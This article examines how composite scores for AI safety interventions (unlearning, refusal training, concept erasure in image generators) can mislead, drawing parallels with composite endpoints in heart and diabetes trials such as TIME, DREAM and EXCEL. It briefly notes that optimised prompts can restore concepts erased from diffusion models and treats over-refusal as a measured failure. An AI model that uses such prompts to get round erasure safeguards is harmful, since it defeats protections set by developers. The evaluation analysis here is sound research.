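# Reporting safety interventions that trade harm removal against retained capability

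## Safety interventions and the scores that sum them up

Safety interventions on AI models are meant to remove something harmful, such as knowledge useful for building a biological weapon, and leave the rest of the model intact. Three kinds have become research fields. Unlearning is meant to undo the effect of particular training data or, in a looser sense of the term, to delete a whole area of knowledge. Refusal training teaches a chatbot to decline certain requests. Concept erasure stops an image generator from depicting chosen objects, artistic styles or nudity. Researchers in each field measure how much of the harm is gone and how much of the model's ability remains, and papers and leaderboards often combine the two results into a single composite score. Clinical trials have long used a similar measure, the composite endpoint, and the medical literature documents how it can mislead.

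### What each intervention changes

In *Position*, a paper on terminology, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give a strict definition of unlearning. They divide a training dataset D into a forget set F, the data whose influence must be removed, and a retain set R = D \ F. The ideal result is the retrained reference model, which developers would get by training from scratch on R alone. Because training involves chance, the definition compares distributions of models. Unlearning is exact if it yields the same distribution as retraining on R, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays within a chosen tolerance τ.

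Retraining a large language model after every deletion request would cost too much, so researchers edit the finished model instead. The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent adjusts them to make the forget set less probable. A variant called gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, acts on the model's internal activity. It pushes the representation of forget data towards a random vector and keeps that of other text close to the original (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026, *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*).

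Much of what papers call unlearning has no forget set. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) distinguish the removal of specific training examples from open-ended tasks that target a broad concept or a hazardous field. Yoon and colleagues would not call the open-ended tasks unlearning, because they first require a policy decision. For example, a model that has to forget bomb-making may or may not also have to forget the related chemistry.

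The distinction affects scoring. If evaluators have a retrained reference model, the target on questions about the forget set is that model's score, which may well be above zero because other data can lead to a partly correct answer. Without a reference, they tend to treat lower scores as better, so a model that refuses every question gets the best possible score. A model can also stop answering the test questions while keeping abilities it gained from the data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. It might stop answering those problems but still solve similar ones, using a skill it learned from the same solutions.

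The knowledge the model has to keep is even harder to define. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that it consists of every fact outside the target, a far larger set that nobody has written out. Any retain set used in a test is therefore a small sample of that knowledge.

Refusal training mostly changes when a model uses its knowledge. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which reports work at OpenAI, describes the traditional version, in which the model learns to answer safe requests in full and decline unsafe ones outright. The paper's example is a question about the electrical circuit for igniting a pyrotechnic charge at a distance. OpenAI's o3 model worked through the calculation when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same figures.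 A model trained this way can make two errors, over-refusal and harmful compliance. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measures the first as the share of benign prompts that a model refuses, and the second as the share of toxic prompts to which it gives an unsafe answer.

Concept erasure edits diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) divides all concepts into an erase set and a preserve set, and uses automatic recognition to check how often the concepts in each still appear in the images. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) divides erasure methods into those that steer generation away from a concept and those that make images of it improbable. An optimised prompt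 can often bring back a concept erased by steering. In the paper's tests, the edits that best resisted such prompts often did more damage to unrelated concepts.

### How a ruined model gets full marks

Each intervention can remove all of the harm in a trivial way. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, and Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, their report on an unlearning competition, that it can end in nonsensical output for all inputs. A model that outputs only nonsense can't leak the information it was meant to unlearn. A chatbot that refuses every request has a harmful compliance rate of zero and an over-refusal rate of 100%. An image generator that produces only grey static never depicts nudity.

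An intervention can remove all of its targets and still damage capabilities it was meant to preserve. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a test in which each method had to erase five classes of object from the image generator Stable Diffusion and preserve five others. A method called UCE erased its targets with a success rate of 100%. But when it was asked for the objects it should have preserved, an image recogniser's top prediction was correct for only 23.4% of the images, against 78.0% for the unedited model. An unedited model keeps all of its capability but removes no harm. Evaluators therefore have to read the harm-removal and retained-capability components together.

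### The parallel with clinical trials

A composite endpoint counts a patient who has any one of several events. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* (Baracaldo-Santamaría, Feliciano-Alfonso and colleagues, 2023) describes major adverse cardiac events (MACE) as the most common example in heart trials. MACE usually covers nonfatal heart attack, nonfatal stroke and cardiovascular death. Most analyses of composite endpoints measure the time to the first event, so a patient who has a mild heart attack in March and dies in June is counted once in the main result, in March. Trialists accept this because more patients reach a composite endpoint than any single event in it, which allows a smaller and shorter trial, and because they want to see the treatment's net effect.

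Composite scores, like composite endpoints, merge outcomes of unequal importance. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* gives the example of an endpoint that combines death and rehospitalisation, and normally treats them as equal events. An unweighted average of harm removed and test accuracy similarly assumes that a point of one counts as much as a point of the other.

The match is loose in other respects. A trial counts events in patients, so the most frequent event dominates the total even if it is the least serious. An AI score usually averages test results, so the component that varies most between models has the most influence on the ranking. Ideally, a treatment lowers the risk of every event in a composite endpoint by a similar proportion, though *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials* found consistent effects across all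 components in only 43.4% of the trials that used such an endpoint. The two parts of an AI score, however, oppose each other by design, since the crudest way to remove more harm is to damage more of the model.

Medicine comes closest to this when an endpoint combines a drug's side effects with the events it prevents. Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues discuss a trial of two anti-clotting drugs, bivalirudin and heparin, whose composite endpoint included heart attack and major bleeding. Patients on heparin had fewer heart attacks but more major bleeds than patients on bivalirudin, and bivalirudin did not significantly reduce the composite endpoint.

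However, models that refuse more benign prompts do not always give fewer unsafe answers. Across 21 language models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). Airavata refused 40.7% of benign prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. These models come from different developers with different training methods, so we can't tell from this correlation what happens when one developer makes one model stricter.

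### Five ways of combining two components

Let H be the share of harm removed and K the capability kept, both between 0 and 1. The arithmetic mean is (H + K) / 2 or, with a weight w on harm removal, wH + (1 − w)K. *Step 6 Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023), a European Commission course on composite indicators, describes the mean's main property as perfect substitutability, meaning that a gain in one component fully makes up for an equal loss in the other. In Caperna's toy example, an option that scores 1 for "safe" and 10 for "yummy" has a mean of 5.5 and ranks above an option that scores 5 on both.

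The harmonic mean, 2HK / (H + K), is closer to the smaller component and is zero when either component is zero. Refusal research uses it as the F1 score, for example in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026). F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and precision, the share of its refusals that concern harmful requests. Precision, and therefore F1, depends on the mix of prompts. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of benign ones has an F1 of 0.90 when there are equal numbers of each, but 0.62 when there are ten benign requests for each harmful one.

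The product, H × K, is also zero when either component is. It gives the same ranking as the geometric mean, which for two components is the square root of the product. On the geometric mean, Caperna's lopsided option falls to 3.2 and the balanced one scores higher, at 5.0. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI's successor to refusal training, which it built into GPT-5, rewards each answer by its helpfulness multiplied by its safety.

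A floor is a minimum score for one component. A model that falls below it is disqualified, whatever its composite score. SemEval-2025 Task 4 set a floor at 75% of the original model's accuracy. Chance correction rescales a component before it is combined with the others. Guessing on a four-option test yields 0.25 on average, so the corrected value is K′ = (K − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), with negative values counted as zero. Atil and colleagues multiply a corrected K by the harm-removal component, so a model that only guesses on the capability test scores zero.

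These formulas can give conflicting results, as two hypothetical models show. Model A removes 95% of the harm and keeps 40% accuracy on a four-option test, while Model B removes 70% and keeps 60%. If the original model had 60% accuracy, a SemEval-style floor would be 45%.

| Way of combining | Formula | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (H + K) / 2 | 0.675 | 0.650 | A |
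| Harmonic mean | 2HK / (H + K) | 0.563 | 0.646 | B |
| Product | H × K | 0.380 | 0.420 | B |
| Floor, then arithmetic mean | (H + K) / 2 if K ≥ 0.45 | out | 0.650 | B |
| Chance correction, then arithmetic mean | (H + K′) / 2 | 0.575 | 0.583 | B |

Only the plain arithmetic mean puts A ahead, and only when harm removal carries more than about 44% of the weight. Correcting for chance raises that threshold to about 52%, so equal weights then favour B by less than a hundredth. The threshold rises because guessing alone would give A 25 of its 40 points. The corrected scores are 0.20 for A and 0.47 for B. With a floor, the result depends on its level, and one of 35% would let both models through and restore A's lead.

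The harmonic mean and the product imply exchange rates between capability and harm removal, even though they have no visible weights. Near model A, one extra point of capability is worth 2.4 points of harm removal under the product and 5.6 under the harmonic mean. Near model B, it is worth 1.2 and 1.4. Both scores are zero when either harm removal or capability is zero, but this offers little protection against a collapsed model unless capability is corrected for chance. A collapsed model that removes all harm and guesses on the test has H = 1 and K = 0.25, so its product is 0.25. Its arithmetic mean is 0.625, almost level with B.

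B is not necessarily the better model, because it leaves six times as much of the harm in place as A does (30% against 5%). A developer might reasonably accept a much less capable model to remove more of the harm if that harm is help with a pathogen, but probably not if it is bad language. The calculation includes that judgement only if someone adds it as a weight or a floor.

Composites go wrong in three ways, in both medicine and AI evaluation. Masking occurs when the composite looks good or neutral while an important component gets worse or does not change. *Prevalence of bias attributable to composite outcome in clinical trials* found that in 6 of 91 trials, the effect on the composite was in the opposite direction to the effect on deaths. Weights are in dispute when another defensible weighting of the components would change the winner, as it does for models A and B. An aggregate misleads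 when readers draw a conclusion from it that the components do not support. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* cites a 2010 study by Cordoba in which the abstracts of 11 of 16 trials with a statistically significant composite falsely implied the same effect on the most important component.

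## Trials where a combined outcome hid what happened to deaths

Death is usually the most important event in a composite endpoint and one of the rarest, so a composite can show a large benefit even when the treatment prevented no deaths or caused some.

### Why trialists combine events

Better treatment has made deaths and heart attacks less frequent, so a trial that counts only deaths has to be very large or very long. *Unstable Angina as a Component of Primary Composite Endpoints* (2022) gives this as the reason heart trials now use composites almost exclusively. *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials* (Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues, 2007) examined 46 composites that mixed very serious events with less serious ones. In the control groups, the median rate was 2.5% for death and other critical events, and 21.7% with all the less serious events added.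 By the standard sample-size formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that cuts events by a quarter needs about 8,600 patients in each group at the lower rate and about 820 at the higher one.

With a composite, investigators also don't have to choose a single main outcome. A heart drug might prevent deaths, strokes and heart attacks, and a trial with only one of these as its main outcome would leave out the other two. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* lists not having to rank the outcomes as a further advantage.

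Including death in the combined outcome also addresses what statisticians call competing risks. A patient who has died can't have a stroke, so a treatment that kills people may appear to prevent strokes. Counting deaths as events keeps them from making the treatment look better. AI evaluators measure retained capability for a similar reason, because a model that has lost most of its capability can't do much harm either.

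### TIME: surgery or drugs for angina

*Validity of composite end points in clinical trials* (Montori, Permanyer-Miralda and colleagues, 2005) describes a 76-year-old man who takes five kinds of medicine but still has disabling angina, which is chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart. His doctor suggests an invasive investigation and possibly surgery. He is reluctant and wants to know how much it would help.

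The TIME trial randomly assigned 301 patients aged 75 or over to the best available drug treatment or to the invasive strategy. Its composite endpoint was death, nonfatal heart attack or hospital admission for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden worsening of the heart's blood supply. At least one of these events occurred in 64.2% of the drug group and 25.5% of the invasive group. The hazard ratio, which is the rate of events in the invasive group divided by the rate in the drug group, was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.45). The man should have the operation if the decision is based on that figure.

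The components give him much less reason to. The invasive group had 78 fewer hospital admissions and six fewer heart attacks than the drug group, but five more deaths. If a heart attack counts the same as an admission, the invasive strategy is better unless a death counts as much as about 17 or more of the other events. Many patients would put the figure higher. The trial also found no difference in quality of life at 12 months, so the avoided admissions don't seem to have left patients feeling much better.

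Five deaths are too few to show that the surgery was dangerous. Montori and colleagues describe only a trend, though the TIME investigators had predicted it because they expected surgery to cause some early deaths. The early excess did not last. Pharmacy Times (2004) reported similar survival in the two groups at six months, one year and four years. TIME therefore gives good evidence about hospital admissions but very little about deaths, even though its composite endpoint includes death and has a narrow confidence interval.

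### DREAM: a drug against "diabetes or death"

DREAM was a much larger trial with a more lopsided combined outcome. *Effect of rosiglitazone on the frequency of diabetes in patients* (DREAM Trial Investigators, 2006) reports on 5,269 adults in 21 countries whose blood glucose was above normal but below the threshold for diabetes. The investigators gave them either rosiglitazone, an existing diabetes drug, or a placebo, and followed them for a median of three years. The primary outcome was a new diagnosis of diabetes or death from any cause. The table shows the counts for each component, as listed by Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues, and adds heart failure.

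| Outcome | Rosiglitazone (2,635 patients) | Placebo (2,634 patients) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or death | 306 | 686 | 0.40 (0.35 to 0.46) |
| Diabetes | 280 | 658 | 0.38 (0.33 to 0.44) |
| Death | 30 | 33 | 0.91 (0.55 to 1.49) |
| Heart failure, outside the composite | 14 | 2 | p = 0.01 |

With rosiglitazone, 380 fewer patients had the combined outcome of diabetes or death. Of the two components, 378 fewer patients developed diabetes and three fewer died. (These add up to slightly more than 380 because a few patients had both events.) The result for deaths is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to a 49% increase.

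The investigators included death because of competing risks, in case diabetes developed at a different rate in people who died. But the composite would have been poor at revealing an increase in deaths. Suppose that 66 patients on rosiglitazone had died instead of 30, twice as many as on placebo. At most 342 patients in that group would then have reached the composite endpoint, or 13.0%, still half the placebo group's 26.0%. The trial's actual protection against such a result was an independent committee that reviewed the data every year, with a guideline for harm that applied to deaths and cardiovascular events separately from the composite. Such a guideline works much like a floor in an AI evaluation.

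The composite outcomes also obscured an increase in heart failure. The primary composite didn't include heart failure. A secondary composite of cardiovascular events did, but its results were much the same in both groups because no other component differed. The investigators still gave the heart failure counts in the abstract and weighed them against the benefit. For every 1,000 people treated for three years, there were about 144 fewer cases of diabetes and four or five more of heart failure.

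There were only 16 cases, none of them fatal, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The American College of Cardiology's *Diabetes Reduction Assessment With Ramipril and Rosiglitazone Medication* (2010), a summary of the trial, notes that the PROactive trial found the same problem with a related drug, pioglitazone, and that fluid retention may explain both. DREAM had also excluded people with existing heart disease. Its investigators point out that heart failure was about ten times as frequent in the earlier trial, whose patients were at high cardiovascular risk.

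Montori, Isley and Guyatt (2007) argue in *Waking up from the DREAM of preventing diabetes with drugs* that the trial showed a 62% reduction in diabetes, and that it is a mistake to read it as showing a 60% reduction in death or diabetes. They also question the value of that result, because a diagnosis of diabetes is a stand-in for the complications patients fear and depends on blood glucose, which rosiglitazone lowers directly. The drug may have treated early diabetes without preventing it. On their best-case figures, a patient with a 25% risk of needing a diabetes drug would have to take one for three years to lower the later risk to 10%.

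### Montori's three questions

Montori and colleagues (2005) propose three questions for deciding whether to rely on a composite endpoint. Are the components of similar importance to patients? Did the more and less important components occur about equally often? Did the treatment have a similar relative effect on each, and is there a biological reason to expect that? The further the answers are from yes, the more a reader needs to see the results for each component.

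Simple arithmetic explains why these are the right questions. Let *p* be the share of control patients who have a given event, and *r* the proportion by which the treatment reduces it. If few patients have more than one event, the reduction in the composite is approximately

Σ(*p* × *r*) / Σ*p*

which is an average of the separate effects, weighted by how often each event occurs. In DREAM's placebo group there were 658 cases of diabetes and 33 deaths, so diabetes had about 95% of the weight and death 5%. Nobody would choose those weights on purpose. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* (2026) describes the same mechanism in recent trials of kidney disease, where the most frequent component can still dominate the result.

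If a treatment affects every component equally, the composite result is right for each of them, however they are weighted. It also doesn't matter to the patient which component the treatment prevents if all are equally important. Montori and colleagues give the example of a trial of aspirin around surgery on the neck arteries, which combined death with stroke, an outcome many patients would consider nearly as bad. They contrast it with a trial in lung disease that combined death and mechanical ventilation with the need for a short course of steroids, which is trivial by comparison.

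TIME fails on all three questions. Most patients would accept several short hospital stays to avoid dying, admissions far outnumbered deaths and heart attacks, and there was good reason to expect surgery to affect them differently. The estimates for deaths and admissions pointed in opposite directions. DREAM fails on all three just as clearly. Death matters far more than a diabetes diagnosis, diabetes was 20 times as frequent as death in the placebo group, and the reductions were 62% for diabetes and 9% for deaths. Rosiglitazone acts on glucose, which has little to do with many of the causes of death among people in their fifties, the typical age in DREAM.

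### How often this happens

*Composite outcomes in randomized trials* (Freemantle, Calvert and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 167 trials from nine medical journals, with 300,276 patients in total. Every trial had a composite endpoint that included death from any cause. The effect on the composite was statistically significant in 79 trials, but in 60 of those the effect on deaths was not. Another six trials found a significant effect on deaths but not on the composite, so combining events can also hide a real effect on deaths when the treatment doesn't influence the other events.

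Some of the treatments in the 60 trials may still have saved lives. Trialists use composites because they expect too few deaths for a separate test, so a non-significant result for deaths may simply mean that the trial was too small. The figure does show that most trials with a significant composite result lacked firm evidence about deaths. Freemantle and colleagues found that the reports nevertheless tended to imply that the composite result applied to the individual components.

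The review by Ferreira-González and colleagues is more informative on this point because it looked at the size of the effects. It covered 114 heart trials published in six journals between January 2002 and June 2003. Eleven physicians sorted the outcomes into five grades of importance, from death down to minor events such as undefined angina. The pooled relative risk reduction was 8% for death, 15% for major events, 25% for moderate ones and 33% for minor ones. The estimate for minor events comes from only nine trials and has a wide confidence interval (7% to 51%), while the estimate for death is much more precise (4% to 13%). On average, the treatments prevented some deaths, but far fewer than a reader would expect from the combined outcomes.

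The less serious events were also more frequent. Median rates in the control groups were between 3.3% and 3.7% for the three most serious grades, 12.3% for moderate events and 8.0% for minor ones. The events that responded best to treatment therefore tended to contribute most to the combined outcome. Of the 46 composites that mixed grades and had enough data, 27 were statistically significant. Only seven remained so when the reviewers left out the moderate and minor events, partly because results are less certain with fewer events. The reviewers found no significant link between industry funding and these imbalances.

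One example is a trial of irbesartan, a blood pressure drug, in patients with diabetes and kidney disease. Compared with another drug, amlodipine, it reduced the composite endpoint by 24%. The main contributor was a 39% drop in the number of patients whose result on a blood test for kidney function doubled. Deaths were 5% higher on irbesartan, with a confidence interval from a 22% reduction to a 42% increase.

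In *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials*, Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues (2010) reviewed how composite outcomes were reported in 40 trials published in 2008. Two of the reviewers picked the most important component of each composite without seeing the results, and in 33 trials it was death. In 28 trials the components were not of similar importance, and 20 of these combined death with hospital admission or with procedures that require it.

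Their count of 11 misleading abstracts, among 16 trials in which only the composite outcome was significant, depends on a strict definition of "misleading". Two abstracts listed all the components joined by "and", which is plainly misleading. The other nine named a class of events, such as "reduced the incidence of major cardiovascular events", which some readers would find acceptable shorthand.

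The definition of the composite also changed between the abstract, the methods and the results in 13 of the 40 reports. Eight of the changes were small, such as whether "heart attack" included fatal ones, but in five reports components appeared or disappeared. In four trials, the investigators stated that they had constructed the composite after the fact. In three of these, the planned composite had not been significant and the new one was. Cordoba and colleagues calculate that investigators choosing among nine outcomes could form 502 different composites, of which about 25 would be significant by chance if the treatment did nothing.

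Even careful readers can't always tell from a trial report how many patients died. One report counted only the first event each patient had, so it left out anyone who had a complication and then died. In a trial of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, two reviewers tried to work out the number of cardiovascular deaths from the published table. One method gave 12 in each group, and the other gave 31 on the drug and 37 on placebo.

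In the review's clearest case of masking, a trial drug significantly reduced the composite of nonfatal heart attack and death but significantly increased deaths. Cordoba and colleagues imagine a doctor trying to explain this to a patient, who ends up confused about whether the drug makes dying more or less likely.

### When a composite holds up

Cordoba and colleagues conclude that trialists should generally avoid composite outcomes. This advice is stronger than the evidence requires, because some composites represent their components well. The table shows relative reductions in four trials. Deaths are from any cause in DREAM and from cardiovascular causes in the other three.

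| Trial and drug | Composite | Death | Other components |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM, rosiglitazone | 60% | 9% | diabetes 62% |
| LIFE, losartan | 13% | 11% | stroke 25%, heart attack −7% |
| HOPE, ramipril | 22% | 26% | heart attack 20%, stroke 32% |
| DAPA-HF, dapagliflozin | 26% | 18% | worsening heart failure 30% |

Montori and colleagues' example of a sound composite outcome comes from HOPE, which compared ramipril with placebo in 9,297 high-risk patients. The components are all serious, their frequencies were of the same order of magnitude, and ramipril significantly reduced each of them.

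DAPA-HF tested dapagliflozin in 4,744 patients with heart failure. Its composite outcome combined cardiovascular death with worsening heart failure, defined as a hospital admission or an urgent visit for intravenous treatment. An urgent visit is less serious than death, so the components are at best partly comparable in importance, but their similar frequencies and effects make up for this. BCcampus' *Composite outcome*, a teaching text, gives rates of 10% on dapagliflozin and 14% on placebo for worsening heart failure, and 10% and 12% for cardiovascular death. The hazard ratios were 0.70 (0.59 to 0.83) and 0.82 (0.69 to 0.98), so each component shows a benefit by itself. The Hospitalist reported that deaths from any cause also fell, by 17%.

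In DAPA-HF, the average effect is a reduction of between 18% and 30%, however much weight a reader gives to death. In DREAM, the reduction can be anywhere from 9% to 62%, and in TIME a heavy enough weight on death turns the benefit into a harm. The best defence of a composite is that its conclusion holds whatever the weights, as in DAPA-HF. That defence seldom applies to scores for AI safety interventions, because an intervention that removes harm at the expense of capability improves one component and worsens the other, so the verdict depends on the weights.

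Trialists also cannot assume in advance that a treatment will affect each component of a combined outcome similarly. LIFE compared losartan with atenolol, an older blood pressure drug, and used nearly the same components as HOPE, with an equally good biological rationale. Its investigators concluded that losartan prevented more cardiovascular illness and death. But as Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues point out, only the reduction in strokes was statistically significant, and losartan patients had slightly more heart attacks (198 against 188).

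## Arguments over weights and definitions in heart trials

A plain composite endpoint has weights even when nobody chooses them. They depend on how often each event occurs, as in DREAM, and on when it occurs. In the usual analysis of time to first event, an early event counts for more than a late one, regardless of severity. Reed and Gouda (2025) point out in *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* that a patient hospitalized at three months ranks as worse off than one who dies later.

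*Composite end points and competing risks analysis* gives an extreme example, an invented trial with 91 patients in each group. In the control group, 49 patients go into hospital within 50 days and nobody dies. In the treated group, 49 patients die, all after day 100. The hazard ratio is 0.68 in favour of the treatment (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.02), although more than half of the treated patients die.

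Real trials leave out deaths in the same way. EMPEROR-Preserved tested the drug empagliflozin in heart failure and counted cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions for heart failure. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024) note in *The win ratio in cardiology trials* that the trial's main analysis left out 148 cardiovascular deaths, 32% of the total, because those patients had already been admitted for heart failure.

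### EXCEL: stents or bypass surgery

When the left main coronary artery narrows, a cardiologist can hold it open with stents, which are small mesh tubes, or a surgeon can route blood around it with a bypass graft. The EXCEL trial, funded by the stent maker Abbott Vascular, randomly assigned 948 patients to stents and 957 to surgery. Its composite endpoint was death, stroke or heart attack. Stone, Kappetein and colleagues (2019) give these results in *Five-Year Outcomes after PCI or CABG for Left Main Coronary Disease*:

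| Outcome at five years | Stents | Surgery | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, stroke or heart attack | 22.0% | 19.2% | 2.8 (−0.9 to 6.5) |
| Death from any cause | 13.0% | 9.9% | 3.1 (0.2 to 6.1) |
| Definite cardiovascular death | 5.0% | 4.5% | 0.5 (−1.4 to 2.5) |
| Heart attack | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.4 (−1.3 to 4.2) |
| Stroke | 2.9% | 3.7% | −0.8 (−2.4 to 0.9) |
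| Repeat procedure, outside the composite | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.9 (3.7 to 10.0) |

The investigators concluded that stents and surgery did not differ significantly on the composite outcome. But 31 more patients per 1,000 had died after stents than after surgery, a difference the composite hid.

Defenders of stents can reply that the interval for deaths only just excludes zero, and that the trial tested many outcomes. Definite cardiovascular deaths, which are the most likely to depend on the choice of procedure, account for only 0.5 points of the 3.1-point excess. But doctors can misjudge the cause of a death, which is a good reason to count all deaths. The excess may be due to chance, but a reader who saw only the composite would not know about it.

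"No significant difference" is a weaker finding than non-inferiority. The investigators had set a non-inferiority margin of 4.2 percentage points at three years, and stents met it. *Mechanisms and Definitions of Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction* also describes the five-year result as non-inferiority, but the upper end of the confidence interval at five years was 6.5 points. A five-year margin could reasonably be wider because more events accumulate, but probably not 50% wider.

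### Which heart attacks count

The fiercest argument about EXCEL concerned heart attacks around the time of the procedure. Stents and surgery can both injure heart muscle, which releases an enzyme, CK-MB, that a blood test can detect. EXCEL used a definition from the SCAI, a society of cardiologists, under which a large enough rise in CK-MB alone counted as a heart attack, with the same threshold for both treatments. The main alternative, the Universal Definition, also requires other evidence, such as changes in the heart's electrical activity.

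Critics of the single threshold argue that it is unfair to surgery, because surgeons handle and cut the heart, which releases some enzyme even when the patient has had no heart attack in the ordinary sense. The European surgeons' association, EACTS, contended that under the Universal Definition the heart attack rate would have been about 80% higher with stents than with surgery. According to *Revascularization strategies in Non-ST segment elevation myocardial infarction*, the protocol listed that analysis as a secondary outcome, but the first publication left it out. The investigators explained that the Universal Definition relies on another blood marker, troponin, and that many troponin measurements were missing because the protocol had made them optional.

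A later substudy applied both definitions to EXCEL's patients, using CK-MB where troponin was missing. Heart attacks around the procedure were more common after surgery than after stents under the trial's own definition. Switching to the Universal Definition substantially lowered the rate after surgery but hardly changed the rate after stents. The substudy also found the investigators' best argument for their definition, which is that heart attacks counted by it were associated with death within five years after either treatment, whereas those counted by the Universal Definition were associated with death only after surgery. EXCEL's definition therefore identified patients at higher risk, but it could still count more mild injuries in one group than in the other.

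A fairly small change in the composite's event count would have altered the verdict. If the difference had been 3.8 points, with an interval of the same width, the result would have been significantly worse for stents. Removing about ten of the 957 surgery patients from the event count would have produced that difference, provided that a heart attack around the procedure was their only event.

NOBLE, a trial of the same two treatments in 1,201 patients, left out these heart attacks and counted repeat procedures as events. *Invasive Treatment of Left Main Coronary Artery Disease* reports that 28% of its stent patients and 19% of its surgery patients reached the composite endpoint (hazard ratio 1.58, 1.24 to 2.01), so stents failed the test of non-inferiority. Deaths were similar in the two groups (hazard ratio 1.08, 0.74 to 1.59). In EXCEL, by contrast, the composite did not clearly favour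 either treatment, but more patients died after stents. Some of the contrast between the trials may be chance, but much of the difference between their composites comes from what each trial counted.

Cardiologists still don't agree on how to define a periprocedural myocardial infarction. *Effect of Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction After Initial Revascularization With Left Main PCI* describes continuing uncertainty about which blood marker to use, how high it must rise, and whether a diagnosis needs supporting evidence. *Beyond CABG vs. PCI*, a 2026 review, still describes EXCEL's definition and its reporting of late deaths as debated.

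### Setting the weights openly

Trialists can replace the accidental weights in a composite with chosen ones by multiplying each event by a value for how bad it is compared with death. The difficulty is deciding whose values to use. Reed and Gouda found that most applications rely on small groups of clinicians, on published quality-of-life values from cost-effectiveness research, or on how strongly each event predicts death. *Delphi-Consensus Weights for Ischemic and Bleeding Events* is an example of the first approach. Its experts rated the severity of each event anonymously and agreed so well that the organisers stopped after the second round, but their agreement is weak evidence of whether patients would agree with them.

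Patients and trialists seem to disagree. Researchers in Kansas City asked 785 heart patients and 164 heart trial authors to divide 25 points among five events by importance. The table gives the average weights, with death set at 1.

| Event | Patients | Trial authors |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 1 |
| Heart attack | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Stroke | 1.08 | 0.53 |
| Procedure to reopen or bypass an artery | 0.48 | 0.20 |
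| Hospital admission for angina | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The patients' weights also varied with age. Those under 45 gave a stroke less than half the weight of a death, and those aged 85 or over gave it more than three times the weight of a death.

Such differences can reverse a trial's conclusion. Suppose a treatment prevents 30 repeat procedures per 1,000 patients but causes ten extra deaths. An unweighted composite shows 20 fewer events. With the patients' weights, the avoided procedures are worth about 14 deaths, so the treatment is still beneficial overall. With the trial authors' weights, they are worth only six, so the treatment does more harm than good.

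In SYNTAX, an earlier trial of stents and bypass surgery, the composite endpoint at one year favoured surgery (12.4% against 17.8%). But *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* points out that stent patients had a quarter of the risk of stroke. They also had more than twice the risk of needing another procedure. A patient who dreads a stroke and doesn't much mind a second procedure could sensibly choose stents.

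In EXCEL, by contrast, the weights hardly matter. When the survey's weights are applied to the differences in deaths, heart attacks and strokes, the excess harm with stents is equivalent to 3.8 percentage points of deaths using the patients' weights and 3.6 using the trial authors' weights. To reverse that result, a stroke would have to count almost four times as much as a death, even if heart attacks were given no weight. The dispute over EXCEL is about how to define a heart attack and whether the excess of deaths is real.

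The survey's numbers are less reliable than they look. By the patients' average, four hospital admissions for angina are worse than one death. Surgery in TIME would then be an easy choice, because the admissions it avoided would far outweigh the extra deaths. The method may partly explain why death gets so little weight. Someone who divides 25 whole points among the events and gives each at least one can value death at no more than 21 times an admission, and people dividing points tend to avoid that extreme. Reed and Gouda add that the results of such exercises depend on which events are listed, and that the method has little theoretical basis.

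Other methods derive weights from people's choices. In best-worst scaling, people pick the most and least important items from several short lists. A study of 1,028 patients with an irregular heartbeat used this method to weight nine events and found much the same order in every group, though the sizes of the weights varied by sex and race. A discrete choice experiment asks people to choose between hypothetical treatments with different risks, but investigators can change the weights by widening or narrowing the range of risks they present.

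Weights also depend on how the survey describes an event. Some people read about a disabling stroke and assume a full recovery, while doctors who rate a heart attack tend to include the deaths that may follow. In *Are component endpoints equal?*, Vaanholt, Kok and colleagues (2018) partly addressed this problem by asking patients separately about minor strokes and heart attacks and about those that cause permanent disability. In *Weighting composite endpoints in clinical trials*, 73% of patients preferred bypass surgery when the researchers named the procedures, and a larger share preferred it when the researchers described only the outcomes.

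### The win ratio

Pocock and colleagues say that difficulty agreeing on weights has held back weighted composites. The win ratio requires only an order, such as death first, then stroke, then a hospital admission, which is easier to agree on. Wang, Ariti and colleagues (2011) presented the method in a short conference paper, *The win ratio*, and the same team, led by Pocock, published the full version in 2012.

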